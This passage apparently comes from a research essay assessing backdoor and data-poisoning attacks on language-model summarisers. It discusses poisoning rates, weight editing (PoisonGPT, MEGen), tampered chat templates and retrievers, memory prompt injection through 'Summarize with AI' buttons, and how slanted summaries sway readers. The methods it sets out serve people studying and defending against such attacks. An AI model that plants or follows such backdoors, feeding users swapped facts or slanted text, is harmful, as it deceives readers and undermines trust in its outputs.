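However, the percentages also fit a much smaller test. The summary results could be 39 of 40 clean summaries and 36 of 60 triggered ones, for a total of 100 examples. The creative-writing figure, 93.62% before rounding, could be 44 of 47. It can't come from exactly 400 triggered examples, because 374 successes would be 93.50% and 375 would be 93.75%, although a slightly uneven split of the 800 could produce it. The basic test on C4 is stronger evidence for the smaller number. Its clean accuracy of 88.89% and success rate of 96.36% fit 40 of 45 and 53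 of 55, again 100 in total, whereas 800 examples would have to be split unevenly, such as 360 to 440, to give those figures. If the summary test had only 60 triggered articles, the margin of error would be about 12 points, so the true success rate could be anywhere from 48% to 72%.

The attacker controlled much of the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained Switch Transformer on 10,000 examples per task and poisoned half of them. Those 5,000 or so examples are almost ten times the 520 that Yan and colleagues used to turn an assistant against OpenAI. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers*, poisoning 0.1% of the examples was usually enough, which is only about 450 even in the largest training set, of 454,451.

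BadSwitch may need fewer poisoned examples. On SST-2, its success rate was 64.9% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 87.8% at 10%, but fell to 47.6% at 20%, which makes any trend hard to see. Roughly half of the sentences in SST-2 are already positive, and it is unclear from the paper whether the triggered test sentences included those. If they did, an untampered model would have a success rate of about 50%, and 64.9% would be a small effect. Zhao and colleagues did not try lower poisoning rates on summaries.

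### Why a fact swap is harder to learn

One would expect the gap between 60% and 93.6%, given how the two tasks differ. A model only has to detect the trigger to write "You are wrong!". It has to do more to falsify the Harrow Bay story: write a normal summary, identify £2.4 million as a figure it can change, replace it with a believable one and leave everything else alone. It must also do this for other articles, where the figure might be a death toll.

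A swapped fact also gives the model less to learn from than a fixed sentence does. Suppose a summary has 30 word pieces and the attacker changes one. The training loss adds up a penalty for each piece, so 29 of the 30 penalties train the model to summarise normally and only one trains it to make the error. That one also works against ordinary training, which rewards a summariser for copying names and numbers correctly. With a fixed sentence, every piece of the attacker's text is identical in all 5,000 poisoned examples.

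The probability of a wrong answer can also be split among many options. Suppose a partly trained model, given a triggered article, assigns a probability of 40% to the correct "£2.4 million" and 5% to each of 12 wrong figures. If the model always writes the most likely option, it will write the correct figure every time, even though the wrong figures total 60%. If the attack's target were instead a fixed sentence, such as "You are wrong!", the whole 60% would go to that sentence, and the model would write it every time.

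An attacker can avoid this problem by always making the same swap. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) describes attacks of this kind on translation and summarisation. In its example, the English sentence "I want to ask Brunson to reconsider his action" is translated into German with "Ossis" in place of "Brunson". The name is both the trigger and the word to be changed, so the model doesn't have to find a suitable fact, and the researchers count a success whenever the chosen word appears in the output. The BadSwitch paper doesn't make clear whether its change from "America" to "Germany" is a fixed pair like this or one of many different swaps. The difference matters because a model that has memorised a list of pairs can't falsify an article that contains none of them.

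In the data-leaking test, the model also had to produce a different output for each input, yet it succeeded 90.2% of the time. Varied outputs therefore do not fully explain the lower score on summaries. Copying a whole prompt follows one simple rule throughout, whereas a fact swap breaks the usual rule at a single point. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) describes another of the simpler backdoors, which makes a summariser return a summary several times longer than the user requested. Those summaries remain faithful to the article, so the model has to learn when to write at length but not how to get a fact wrong.

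More capable models may produce selective errors much more easily. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested a backdoor that acts while a model is in use and involves no retraining. The researchers asked each model 500 factual questions under each of several conditions. Accuracy fell clearly on every model when the backdoor was in place and the question contained the trigger, and the wrong answers were fluent and plausible. The trigger alone or the backdoor alone changed accuracy by no more than 0.017 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The BadSwitch summary test lacked these comparisons. The answers were single sentences rather than summaries, but the models could evidently produce believable errors without thousands of training examples.

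### Poisoned summarisers with no trigger

Thota and Nilizadeh attacked summarisers without using a trigger, so their results show what poisoned data can do to a summariser but not whether a trigger could switch the behaviour on and off.

In 2024 experiments, Thota and Nilizadeh chose which training summaries to invert by estimating which examples most influenced a model's predictions. GPT-3.5 wrote the inverted versions. The researchers trained three summarisers, BART, T5 and Pegasus, on news stories from MultiNews and scientific abstracts from Multi-XScience. They then used a classifier to compare the sentiment of the sentences in each summary with that of the matching sentences in the source.

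They also checked whether examples chosen with one model would work on another. These are some of the results, as percentages of inverted summaries at different poisoning rates:

| Collection | Model used to choose examples | Model trained on them | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNews | BART | T5 | 23.5 | 80.4 | 88.5 | 93.5 |
| MultiNews | T5 | BART | 58.5 | 70.6 | 86.5 | 90.5 |
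| Multi-XScience | BART | T5 | 8.7 | 58.5 | 76.5 | 86.5 |
| Multi-XScience | T5 | BART | 13.5 | 63.5 | 80.5 | 88.5 |

The high inversion rates at 20% and 30% poisoning are surprising. Without a trigger, nothing marks the articles that are supposed to get an inverted summary. A model that only learned how common inversion was in its training data would invert about 20% of its summaries at a poisoning rate of 20%, but T5 inverted 80% on news. The choice of influential examples may be part of the reason, although another model chose them here. Another reason may be that a summary that starts by denying one thing tends to keep denying things.

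In the paper's main example, a model trained on MultiNews with 10% of the data poisoned summarized an article about the theft of rare books from a London warehouse. It wrote, "Thieves have not stolen more than 2 million worth of books", and negated nearly every other detail, including that the thieves had used ropes and that the most valuable book was an edition of Dante. The model had learned to put "not" in its sentences, and no reader would mistake the result for a normal summary.

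The stated aim was to invert sentiment, but the method also changed facts in the training data. In one original training summary, unemployment had dropped to 8.2%. In the inverted version, it had increased to 8.2%, and a commentator's "Bad number" had become "Good number". Text can be slanted without changing the facts, but turning bad news into good news usually requires changing them.

Thota and Nilizadeh's 2026 paper *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* gives an example of the same effect in more fluent prose. The source article reports that a magnitude 6.8 earthquake in central Turkey had killed at least 47 people and left thousands outdoors in freezing temperatures. Before the attack, the summariser described this accurately. After training on MultiNews with 10% of the examples inverted, it omitted the deaths and described a "minor earthquake" that had brought "positive developments". It said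 that rescue teams were celebrating the strength of the buildings and that "Thousands enjoy outdoor camping experiences".

A reader who saw only this summary might well believe parts of it, whereas the book theft is not believable. This is one chosen example, though, and anyone who tried the model on a few well-known disasters would soon notice the problem. A backdoor could make the model write such summaries only about one government's disasters.

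### Changing one fact in each training summary

The 2026 paper also includes an attack much closer to BadSwitch's summary test. Thota and Nilizadeh had GPT-5-mini change one fact in each poisoned training summary, usually a name, an organisation, a place or a date, or a number if there was nothing else. The wording and length stayed nearly the same. They tried this on nine models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and poisoned between 5% and 20% of the training data.

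The paper doesn't report how often the poisoned models got a fact wrong. It is mainly about defences, and its figures for this attack cover detection and repair. There is therefore no trigger-free figure to compare with BadSwitch's uncertain 60%.

In theory, this attack should be weak if the models always write the likeliest option. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 90% of the training summaries contain the correct name, and the wrong names differ from article to article, so the correct name should remain the likeliest. But the sentiment results went far beyond what the poisoning rate would suggest, so this prediction could be wrong too. A trigger would remove the difficulty for the attacker, because the model could learn to get facts wrong only when the trigger is present.

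Thota and Nilizadeh found that poisoned models of every kind copied more from their sources. In 2024, they found that BART began to do this when 7.5% of its data was poisoned, and that T5 and Pegasus did at 10%. In 2026, they scored how closely each summary sentence resembled the nearest sentence in the article. Clean models scored between 0.59 and 0.71, and poisoned ones between 0.77 and 0.90.

For inverted summaries, part of the rise may come from the measure. "Thieves did not cut holes in the roof" is almost the same sentence as "Thieves cut holes in the roof", so it counts as a close copy although it means the opposite. But the attack that changed single facts caused one of the largest rises, and its training summaries were hardly closer to the articles than the original summaries were. The 2024 paper leaves the cause to future research.

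### Medical misinformation in pre-training data

BadSwitch and the attacks by Thota and Nilizadeh all poison fine-tuning data. In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested the effect of adding false medical claims to the much larger body of text used for pre-training. This experiment has no trigger either, because the model learns the false claims along with everything else it learns about medicine.

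The researchers worked with The Pile, a large public collection of training text. TechSpot reports that The Pile contained more than 14 million references to the medical topics they studied, in about 4.5% of its documents. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the material on a chosen topic. Models trained on the altered text gave more false answers on that topic and more harmful answers on medical subjects the researchers had not targeted.

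They then lowered the amount of misinformation to find the smallest amount that would do damage. The lowest harmful amount they found was 0.001% of the training data, according to NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where they work. That would be a million words in a training set of 100 billion. At that level, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained incorrect information, according to TechSpot. Untampered models make medical errors too, so the increase over an untampered model is more useful than the total. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

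This share is far smaller than BadSwitch's 50%, but the two experiments test different tasks. Alber and colleagues' models answered from what they had learned in training, which poisoned text can corrupt. A summariser has the correct fact in the article it is given. To get it to write £24 million, an attacker has to make it ignore the article, and false claims about sea walls elsewhere in its training data might have no effect on that.

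## Who could plant such a backdoor, and has it happened outside the laboratory?

The attackers in the experiments so far had very different amounts of access. Yan and colleagues slanted Alpaca by adding examples to its training data, whereas model spinning and BadSwitch required control of the whole training process. Possible attackers outside the laboratory differ in the same way:

| Attacker | What the attacker can change | How the backdoor reaches users |
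|---|---|---|
| A contributor of training data | Some of the examples a model learns from | A developer trains on them |
| A publisher of modified models | The parameters of a finished model | People download the model |
| The company that builds the model | Everything, including the tests | People use the company's product |
| A supplier of another component | Software that works alongside the model | Developers install it |

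A web search in December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone using a backdoor to slant text or swap facts, apart from demonstrations by researchers. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because an effective slant would be hard to notice, and proving that someone had planted it would be even harder.

### Contributors of training data

Developers train models on a lot of material from people they don't know. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) pointed out that Google had trained one assistant model on more than a thousand public datasets, and that OpenAI had trained on its users' requests. They wanted to know how many malicious contributions it would take to plant a backdoor.

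Wan and colleagues planted backdoors with as few as 100 poisoned examples. They fine-tuned models with up to 11 billion parameters on ten datasets for judging sentiment and toxicity, and put poisoned examples containing the name "James Bond" into five of them. The models then classified negative comments as positive if the comments mentioned James Bond, even on 13 tasks that the models had not seen in training. In a second attack, models often produced a single letter when asked to summarise or translate a text containing the trigger.

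The first result is a wrong label, the second is something any user would notice, and neither is slanted prose. The 100 poisoned examples also made up about 2% of a small training set of roughly 5,000. The experiment's more lasting findings were that the poison spread to tasks the attacker had not touched and that larger models were easier to poison. The 3-billion-parameter model mislabelled the comments more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model.

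Wang and colleagues later found that even fewer examples could be enough. They trained most of their code summarisers on 10,000 examples, and their attack usually passed 80% success when 0.1% of those, or 10 examples, were poisoned. In nearly every setting, success jumped from zero to over 80% somewhere between 3 and 9 poisoned examples. However, the models only had to learn to output one fixed sentence, which is easy.

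The result also depended on the batch size, the number of examples a model processes before each update to its parameters. Wang and colleagues normally used a batch size of 1, so each poisoned example had its own update. With batches of 32, average success at the 0.1% rate fell below 5%. Some of that drop may reflect poor training, since one of the three models barely learned to summarise code with the larger batches.

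They then tested what a single malicious contributor might achieve. Half of the code projects in their source collection had supplied at least 20 functions each, so they planted 20 poisoned examples in much larger training sets. When the training set had 300,000 examples and the trigger was a fixed line of code, two of the three models still produced the attacker's sentence more than 60% of the time, and the third never did. With the full 454,451 examples, the highest rate for any kind of trigger was 14%, and most rates were below 3%. They count this as a successful backdoor, but an attacker would probably want a higher success rate.

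### What 250 documents can do

Pre-training data is far larger, and researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control some percentage of it. Even a tiny percentage of a big model's training data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption.

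The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which gibberish followed a trigger. One hundred documents were not enough to implant the backdoor, but with 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The trigger raised the perplexity of their output by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already means visibly damaged text. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

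The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. A given number of poisoned examples worked about as well when mixed with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000.

A slant or a fact swap may be harder to plant than a backdoor that produces gibberish, because a slanted summary has to make sense and stay on its subject, while almost any random text counts as gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They also tested a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, which is somewhat closer to slant because the text stays coherent. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. But every word of a German sentence demonstrates the behavior the model is meant to learn, whereas a slant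 may depend on a single verb.

A near-constant number of poisoned documents may also not be enough when the trigger is a well-known name. The gibberish experiment used an artificial string that almost never appears in ordinary documents, so extra clean text did nothing to counteract the poison. Joe Biden's name appears in a vast number of ordinary documents, and a larger training set will contain more of them. In the Alpaca experiments, ordinary examples about Biden weakened the slant against him. A near-constant number might therefore be enough to slant a model against Mayor Calder, who is rarely mentioned online, but not against a president. Nobody has tested this in pre-training, although 52 examples were enough to slant Alpaca against Biden in fine-tuning.

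A backdoor planted in pre-training also has to survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether theirs would. One of their backdoors made a model switch to German, and it slowly weakened when they kept training the model on clean text.

Anthropic, in its account of the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviour. It also argues that the attacker's main difficulty is getting a particular page into a particular company's training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. However, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text on Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pre-training collection, or more than a thousand times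 the share that was enough to backdoor the 13-billion-parameter model.

### Publishers of modified models

Anyone can download an open model, alter it and upload the result under a new name, without relying on a developer to collect the right page. They could fine-tune the model on slanted examples or use weight editing, a faster method that changes a small part of the model directly.

Weight editing relies on the idea that some layers of a language model work a little like a lookup table. A pattern of numbers that represents "the first man on the moon" goes in, and a pattern that makes "Armstrong" likely comes out. If $W$ is the grid of numbers in such a layer, $k$ an input pattern and $v$ the output that should follow, an editor looks for a new grid that minimises

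$$\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{old}} \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{new}} \lVert W k_j - v_j \rVert^2$$

The first sum is small if the layer still gives its old outputs for everything else, and the second is small if it gives the chosen new outputs. Researchers developed such methods to correct or update facts without retraining a model, but the same methods can also insert errors.

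In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin edited the weights of an open model with 6 billion parameters so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They put the model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, under the name EleuterAI, which is the real developer's name, EleutherAI, without the "h". The edited model's accuracy on the ToxiGen test differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

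That test reveals very little about the edit, since ToxiGen is about toxic language, not the moon. Huynh and Hardouin were also promoting a tool for proving where a model came from, and Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) called the project a "proof-of-concept and promotional stunt". The fake page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse. Hugging Face disabled the page after Huynh and Hardouin said publicly that the model was malicious.

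PoisonGPT reached a real distribution site, but as a demonstration. It changed what the model recalled, and recalling facts is a different task from summarizing a text. The edited model might still have copied Neil Armstrong's name correctly when summarizing an article that included it, but the demonstration didn't test this.

Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MEGen*, came closer to an attack on summaries. They edited the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 so that one extra word in the user's instruction made it add hostile or alarming statements to its answer. An edit based on five examples succeeded on 96.2% of triggered requests to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles, and edits based on more examples succeeded on 91.6% to 98.0%. Without the trigger, the model added such statements to between 0.6% and 1.4% of summaries, and its ROUGE-1 score on ordinary articles fell by about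 one point, from 28.0. Across all the tasks they tried, an edit took about four minutes at most.

In one example, the model began with an ordinary summary of a story about a former baseball pitcher, then wrote that he was "a dangerous individual" who should be arrested. The editing examples taught the model a set phrase rather than a subtle slant or a fact swap, and the researchers counted a success when that phrase or similar content appeared. Some outputs blended it into the summary quite smoothly, unlike BadSwitch's "You are wrong!". The attack almost never worked on a task that involved picking out people's names from news reports, though it succeeded nearly every time with places and organisations.

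MEGen's trigger limits what an attacker could do because it is a word in the instruction, not in the article. Somebody would have to type that word when asking for a summary. A publisher who wanted every article about Calder to set off the backdoor would need an edit tied to her name, which Qiu and colleagues did not try on summaries.

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model also needs the backdoor to survive any further training by people who download it. Qiu and colleagues' MEGen attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after they trained the edited models further on clean examples of film-review and news-topic classification. They ran this test only on classification, so the result may not carry over to summaries. The summariser slanted by model spinning lost most of its slant after similar training.

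### The company that builds the model

A company that builds a model has all of these options and some that nobody else has. It can choose any poisoning rate, use methods such as model spinning, and decide which test results to publish. Poisoning more data hardly helped virtual prompt injection in Das and colleagues' tests. The builder's advantage is that it doesn't have to guess what somebody else will scrape or download.

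The builder also has less need for a backdoor if it runs the model on its own servers, because it can add a hidden instruction to every conversation and change it later without retraining the model. A backdoor in the parameters makes more sense for a company that gives its model away, because other people then control the instructions.

A single employee who could alter the fine-tuning data but not the instructions would have good reason to hide a change from colleagues as well as from users. Souly and colleagues mention a similar risk, that an attacker might join an outside firm contracted to write fine-tuning data. They add that researchers have not studied this route much.

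### Suppliers of other components

An attacker can put a backdoor in the software a language model depends on, without changing the model itself. One example is the chat template, a small program that arranges a conversation into the format the model requires. It runs every time someone sends a message. People who download open models usually get the template in the same file as the model and have little reason to look at it.

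*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* describes a tampered template that adds a hidden instruction to the conversation when the user's message contains a trigger. The study covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In its test of factual questions, the instruction told the model to give believable wrong answers. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% with an untampered template and no trigger to 14.8% with the backdoor active. The Qwen models had the highest accuracy under attack, at 25.3%, while one 70-billion-parameter Llama model got one question in 500 right.

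When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become, an untampered system gave the correct answer, a priest. With the backdoor active, the answer was a medical doctor, which someone who didn't know the facts would have no reason to doubt.

This attack works like virtual prompt injection, except that the instruction is actually in the model's input, hidden from the user. That makes it much easier than training a behaviour into the model, and a model that follows instructions well will tend to follow the hidden one too. The researchers didn't test slant, but text-davinci-003 usually wrote negatively about OpenAI when openly told to, so a hidden instruction to do the same would probably work on newer models.

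Many people could supply a tampered template. Developers typically release full-size models, and volunteers convert them into smaller files that run on ordinary computers. Anyone who uses one of these files is trusting whoever converted it as well as the original developer. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million files in the most popular format for these smaller copies, across about 180,000 collections.

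An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the retriever, which finds documents for an assistant to read before it answers. Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, tampered with two retrievers without changing the assistant or its document collection. The assistant could search several times for each question, using new search terms as it learned more. When a question contained the trigger, the retriever returned barely relevant documents instead of useful ones.

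Xu and colleagues tested the system on 1,000 questions from each of two collections. They scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. With the trigger, F1 fell by 18.8 to 30.9 points. On questions without it, F1 differed from the untampered system's by less than 2 points.

One of the triggers was the ordinary word "author", so Xu and colleagues also tested 90 unaltered questions that contained it. F1 fell by 13.9 to 34.7 points compared with the untampered retriever. An attacker would not need to insert the trigger into such questions, just as with a politician's name. The attack made answers worse but did not steer them towards any particular falsehood.

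A second version of the attack promoted one document that was already in the collection, an article about Pavia Cathedral in Italy. On at least 99.8% of triggered questions, that article was among the top three results in every search the assistant made. A retriever tampered with this way might slant answers by returning the same hostile newspaper column whenever somebody asked about Mayor Calder. The assistant could summarise the column faithfully and still give a one-sided answer. But the cathedral article was irrelevant to most of the questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant would adopt the opinions of a document promoted this way.

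### The nearest real events

The closest thing to such an attack in ordinary use comes from marketing. Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 different hidden requests from 31 companies that tried to influence what AI assistants would recommend. The companies used these buttons to ask for a summary of the page and also to tell the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants keep notes about a user between conversations, so a single click could affect later answers.

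One request was for the assistant to treat a blog as the best source on cryptocurrency and finance in future conversations. Others came from health services, and one from a computer security company. The most aggressive ones contained whole paragraphs of advertising for the assistant to store in its memory.

A note of this kind is a form of prompt injection that lasts beyond one conversation. Like a backdoor with a semantic trigger, it does nothing until the user brings up a particular subject. But it is stored in one person's account and leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't affect anyone else's answers. The user can also read and delete it in the assistant's settings.

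Microsoft counted attempts, and it gives no figures for how many people clicked or how much their assistants' recommendations changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. Microsoft also sells security software, so it has some interest in drawing attention to threats. Its findings are still good evidence that businesses want slanted answers. All 31 companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and some of the tools for making these buttons were free and openly advertised as a way to get cited by AI. The companies chose a method that required no access to a model or its training data.

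Propaganda websites could instead affect models through their training data. A government or a campaign might publish thousands of articles, hoping that developers would scrape them. If the articles all disparaged one politician, a model might learn to do the same whenever that politician came up, which would look much like a backdoor with a semantic trigger. But the articles would be public, and the model would also learn from everything else on the web about the politician. Anyone who later found the slant would struggle to show whether it came from the propaganda or from the politician's genuine critics.

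## What harm could reach readers?

No researchers appear to have shown people a backdoored model's output and measured what those people noticed or believed. Neither Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov nor Yan and colleagues tested their slanted texts on readers. We have to infer the harm from experiments in which people read text from untampered models, or wrote with their help, after researchers had told the models to take a side. The harm depends on whether readers open the source, whether they notice anything wrong, and whether the text changes what they think or do.

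### Do readers open the source?

AI summaries seem to make people less likely to look at the source. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites evidence that people who see an AI summary in search results are less likely to click on the links that follow. Web browsers now offer summaries too, on the same page as the article. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, point out that these tools are meant to save people from reading the full article, so users have little reason to look for mistakes.

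In 2025, 7% of people who read news online, and 15% of those under 25, got some of it from AI chatbots, according to Reuters Institute figures quoted by the German broadcaster DW. Xia and colleagues describe rapid growth, so both shares have probably risen since. Many of these people also read newspapers or watch television news, so the figures don't show how many depend on summaries alone.

### Do they notice a slant or an error?

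People often fail to notice a slant even when it is fairly blatant. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some received autocomplete suggestions from a model the researchers had told to favour one side. When one participant typed "In my view", the model suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A disclaimer similar to ChatGPT's warning about mistakes did not protect people from the model's influence.

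A summary can also hide disagreement. *First Impressions* describes an experiment by Govers and colleagues in which AI summaries of polarised social media threads made people think the threads were balanced. Someone who read only that Harrow Bay's council had backed the sea wall might not suspect there had been a fight over the library budget.

There is less evidence on false statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The model could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People whose model argued for the theory rated it as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than people whose model argued against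 it.

Those participants heard a sustained argument for a doubtful theory. None of these experiments tested whether a reader would spot one wrong figure in an otherwise accurate summary. Such a reader would have fewer clues, since someone who doesn't know what sea walls cost would find £24 million as plausible as £2.4 million.

### Why ordinary errors would hide a planted one

Even a reader who spots the wrong figure will probably take it for an ordinary AI error, because AI systems get the news wrong so often. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The EBU and BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, found in 31% of answers,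 which included attributing a false claim to a news outlet that had never made it. Major accuracy errors appeared in 20% of the answers, according to Journalism.co.uk's article *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*.

The broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences, which gives them some reason to grade the answers harshly. Developers have also replaced the models since then, and the answers were already improving. The share of answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in a February 2025 study to 37% in the later one, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

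Xia and colleagues reported a more favourable result in July 2026. They used the tools built into three browsers to collect 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles, then used a language model to check every sentence against the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of the sentences in a summary and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. The browser tools had an easier task than the assistants in the EBU study, because those assistants had to find their own sources.

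The 90 summaries that Xia and colleagues examined closely had about ten sentences each. At a rate of 2.5% per sentence, about 22 of every 100 such summaries would contain at least one contradiction if contradictions fell at random. Suppose an auditor runs 100 articles about Mayor Calder through a clean summariser and another 100 through one with a backdoor that adds errors to ten summaries that would otherwise have been correct. The auditor would find 22 faulty summaries in the first set and 32 in the second. With samples of this size, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 12 points, so the extra ten could be due to chance.

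A larger sample of summaries would show whether a backdoor was causing the errors, though the kind of error might reveal it sooner. Xia and colleagues found that most inaccuracies came from loose wording or added background and few from invention, so a series of swapped figures would look unusual. But a reader who has seen only one wrong summary can't detect a pattern.

Slant can also arise without an attack. The browser tools generally made political news more neutral, but not equally for the two American parties. The summary was more neutral than the article for 41.2% of articles favourable to Republicans, but for only 22.6% of those hostile to them. The same figures from an unknown publisher's model might have looked like a planted slant against Republicans. Xia and colleagues suggest that journalists may express praise and hostility in different ways, and that one may survive summarising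 better than the other.

### How far one slanted text moves opinion

The closest test of a slanted summary comes from Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results on benefits, four on harms and four that were neutral. Some people saw only the results. The others also saw a 100-word summary of them, which GPT-4o had written to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summaries added no information, so any difference between the groups could come only from selection and emphasis, as with a backdoor that slants text.

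The table gives the average shift towards the summary's side, compared with people who saw no summary. All three measures used six-point scales.

| Measure | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intention to use it | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Support for a related policy | 0.06 | 0.34 |

Summaries of either kind changed attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), which is usually considered a small effect. Only the summaries of harms clearly changed intentions and policy views. The other summaries' effects on these were the two smallest figures in the table, and chance could explain them. People trusted the summary equally whichever side it took.

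Nobody in the experiment saw a balanced summary, so some of the shift might have come from having a summary at all. Comparing the two groups that saw slanted summaries avoids this problem. Their attitudes differed by 0.77 points, so the direction of the slant mattered a good deal.

The experiment may understate a backdoor's effect because participants had the opposing evidence on the same page, whereas someone who reads only the summary of an article doesn't. It may also overstate the effect because participants answered questions immediately afterwards, and part of the effect would probably have faded. Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. If that holds for politicians, a slant would do more damage to a little-known mayor than to a president.

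Other experiments suggest that people are more easily swayed when they interact with a model than when they only read its writing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a conversation with GPT-4o changed British participants' opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than a written message from the same model, making it 41% more persuasive. These figures imply that the written message had an effect of about 7 points. That is close to the attitude shifts Xu and colleagues found, which were 7.5% and 8% of the length of their scale, although the topics and questions were different. Between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained a month later.

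Writing with a model is a form of interaction too. In the autocomplete experiments, people moved almost half a point towards the model's side on a five-point scale, including those who accepted none of its suggestions. The same suggestions had less influence when people read them as fixed text. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had found a similar effect in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. The assistant's opinion affected both what they wrote and the views they reported in a later survey. Mor Naaman of Cornell worked on both projects, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

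A model's influence on readers depends on its purpose as well as its format. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models told to argue for a side with the same models just giving information. Arguing sharply increased a model's influence on people's opinions, while informing had no detectable effect, even though the models had political leanings. A backdoored summary falls somewhere between these cases because it looks like information but is meant to influence the reader. Xu and colleagues' summaries had the same mixture, and they changed attitudes.

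### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these effects come from short experiments in which people paid attention to a text because researchers asked them to. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in everyday use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups got an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the model openly tried to persuade them.

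Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two groups would have a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations, or less after adjusting for people's earlier views. The true covert effect could therefore be zero or a few times the estimate, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of the open conversation.

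This design resembles a backdoor attack in two ways. The chatbot behaved normally until a particular subject came up, as a model with a semantic trigger does, and nobody had told users to expect persuasion. Users also chose what to talk about. Someone who uses an assistant mainly for recipes and spreadsheets will seldom activate a political trigger, so the slant can have little effect on them. Laboratory experiments remove this limit by showing the slanted text to every participant.

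Other features of the study apply less well to summarisers. The chatbot had the hard task of always arguing against what the user already thought. A slanted summariser gives everybody the same slant, including people who have never heard of Mayor Calder and have no opinion to defend. In a long chat about household budgets, a remark about economic policy may be an aside. Someone who asks for a summary of an article about Calder wants to know what happened, so the slanted text is the main thing they read about it. The study also measured a political attitude, so it provides little evidence about the effect of false facts.

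I would therefore take 1 point as a rough guide for slant on a familiar political question, and expect more on an obscure one.

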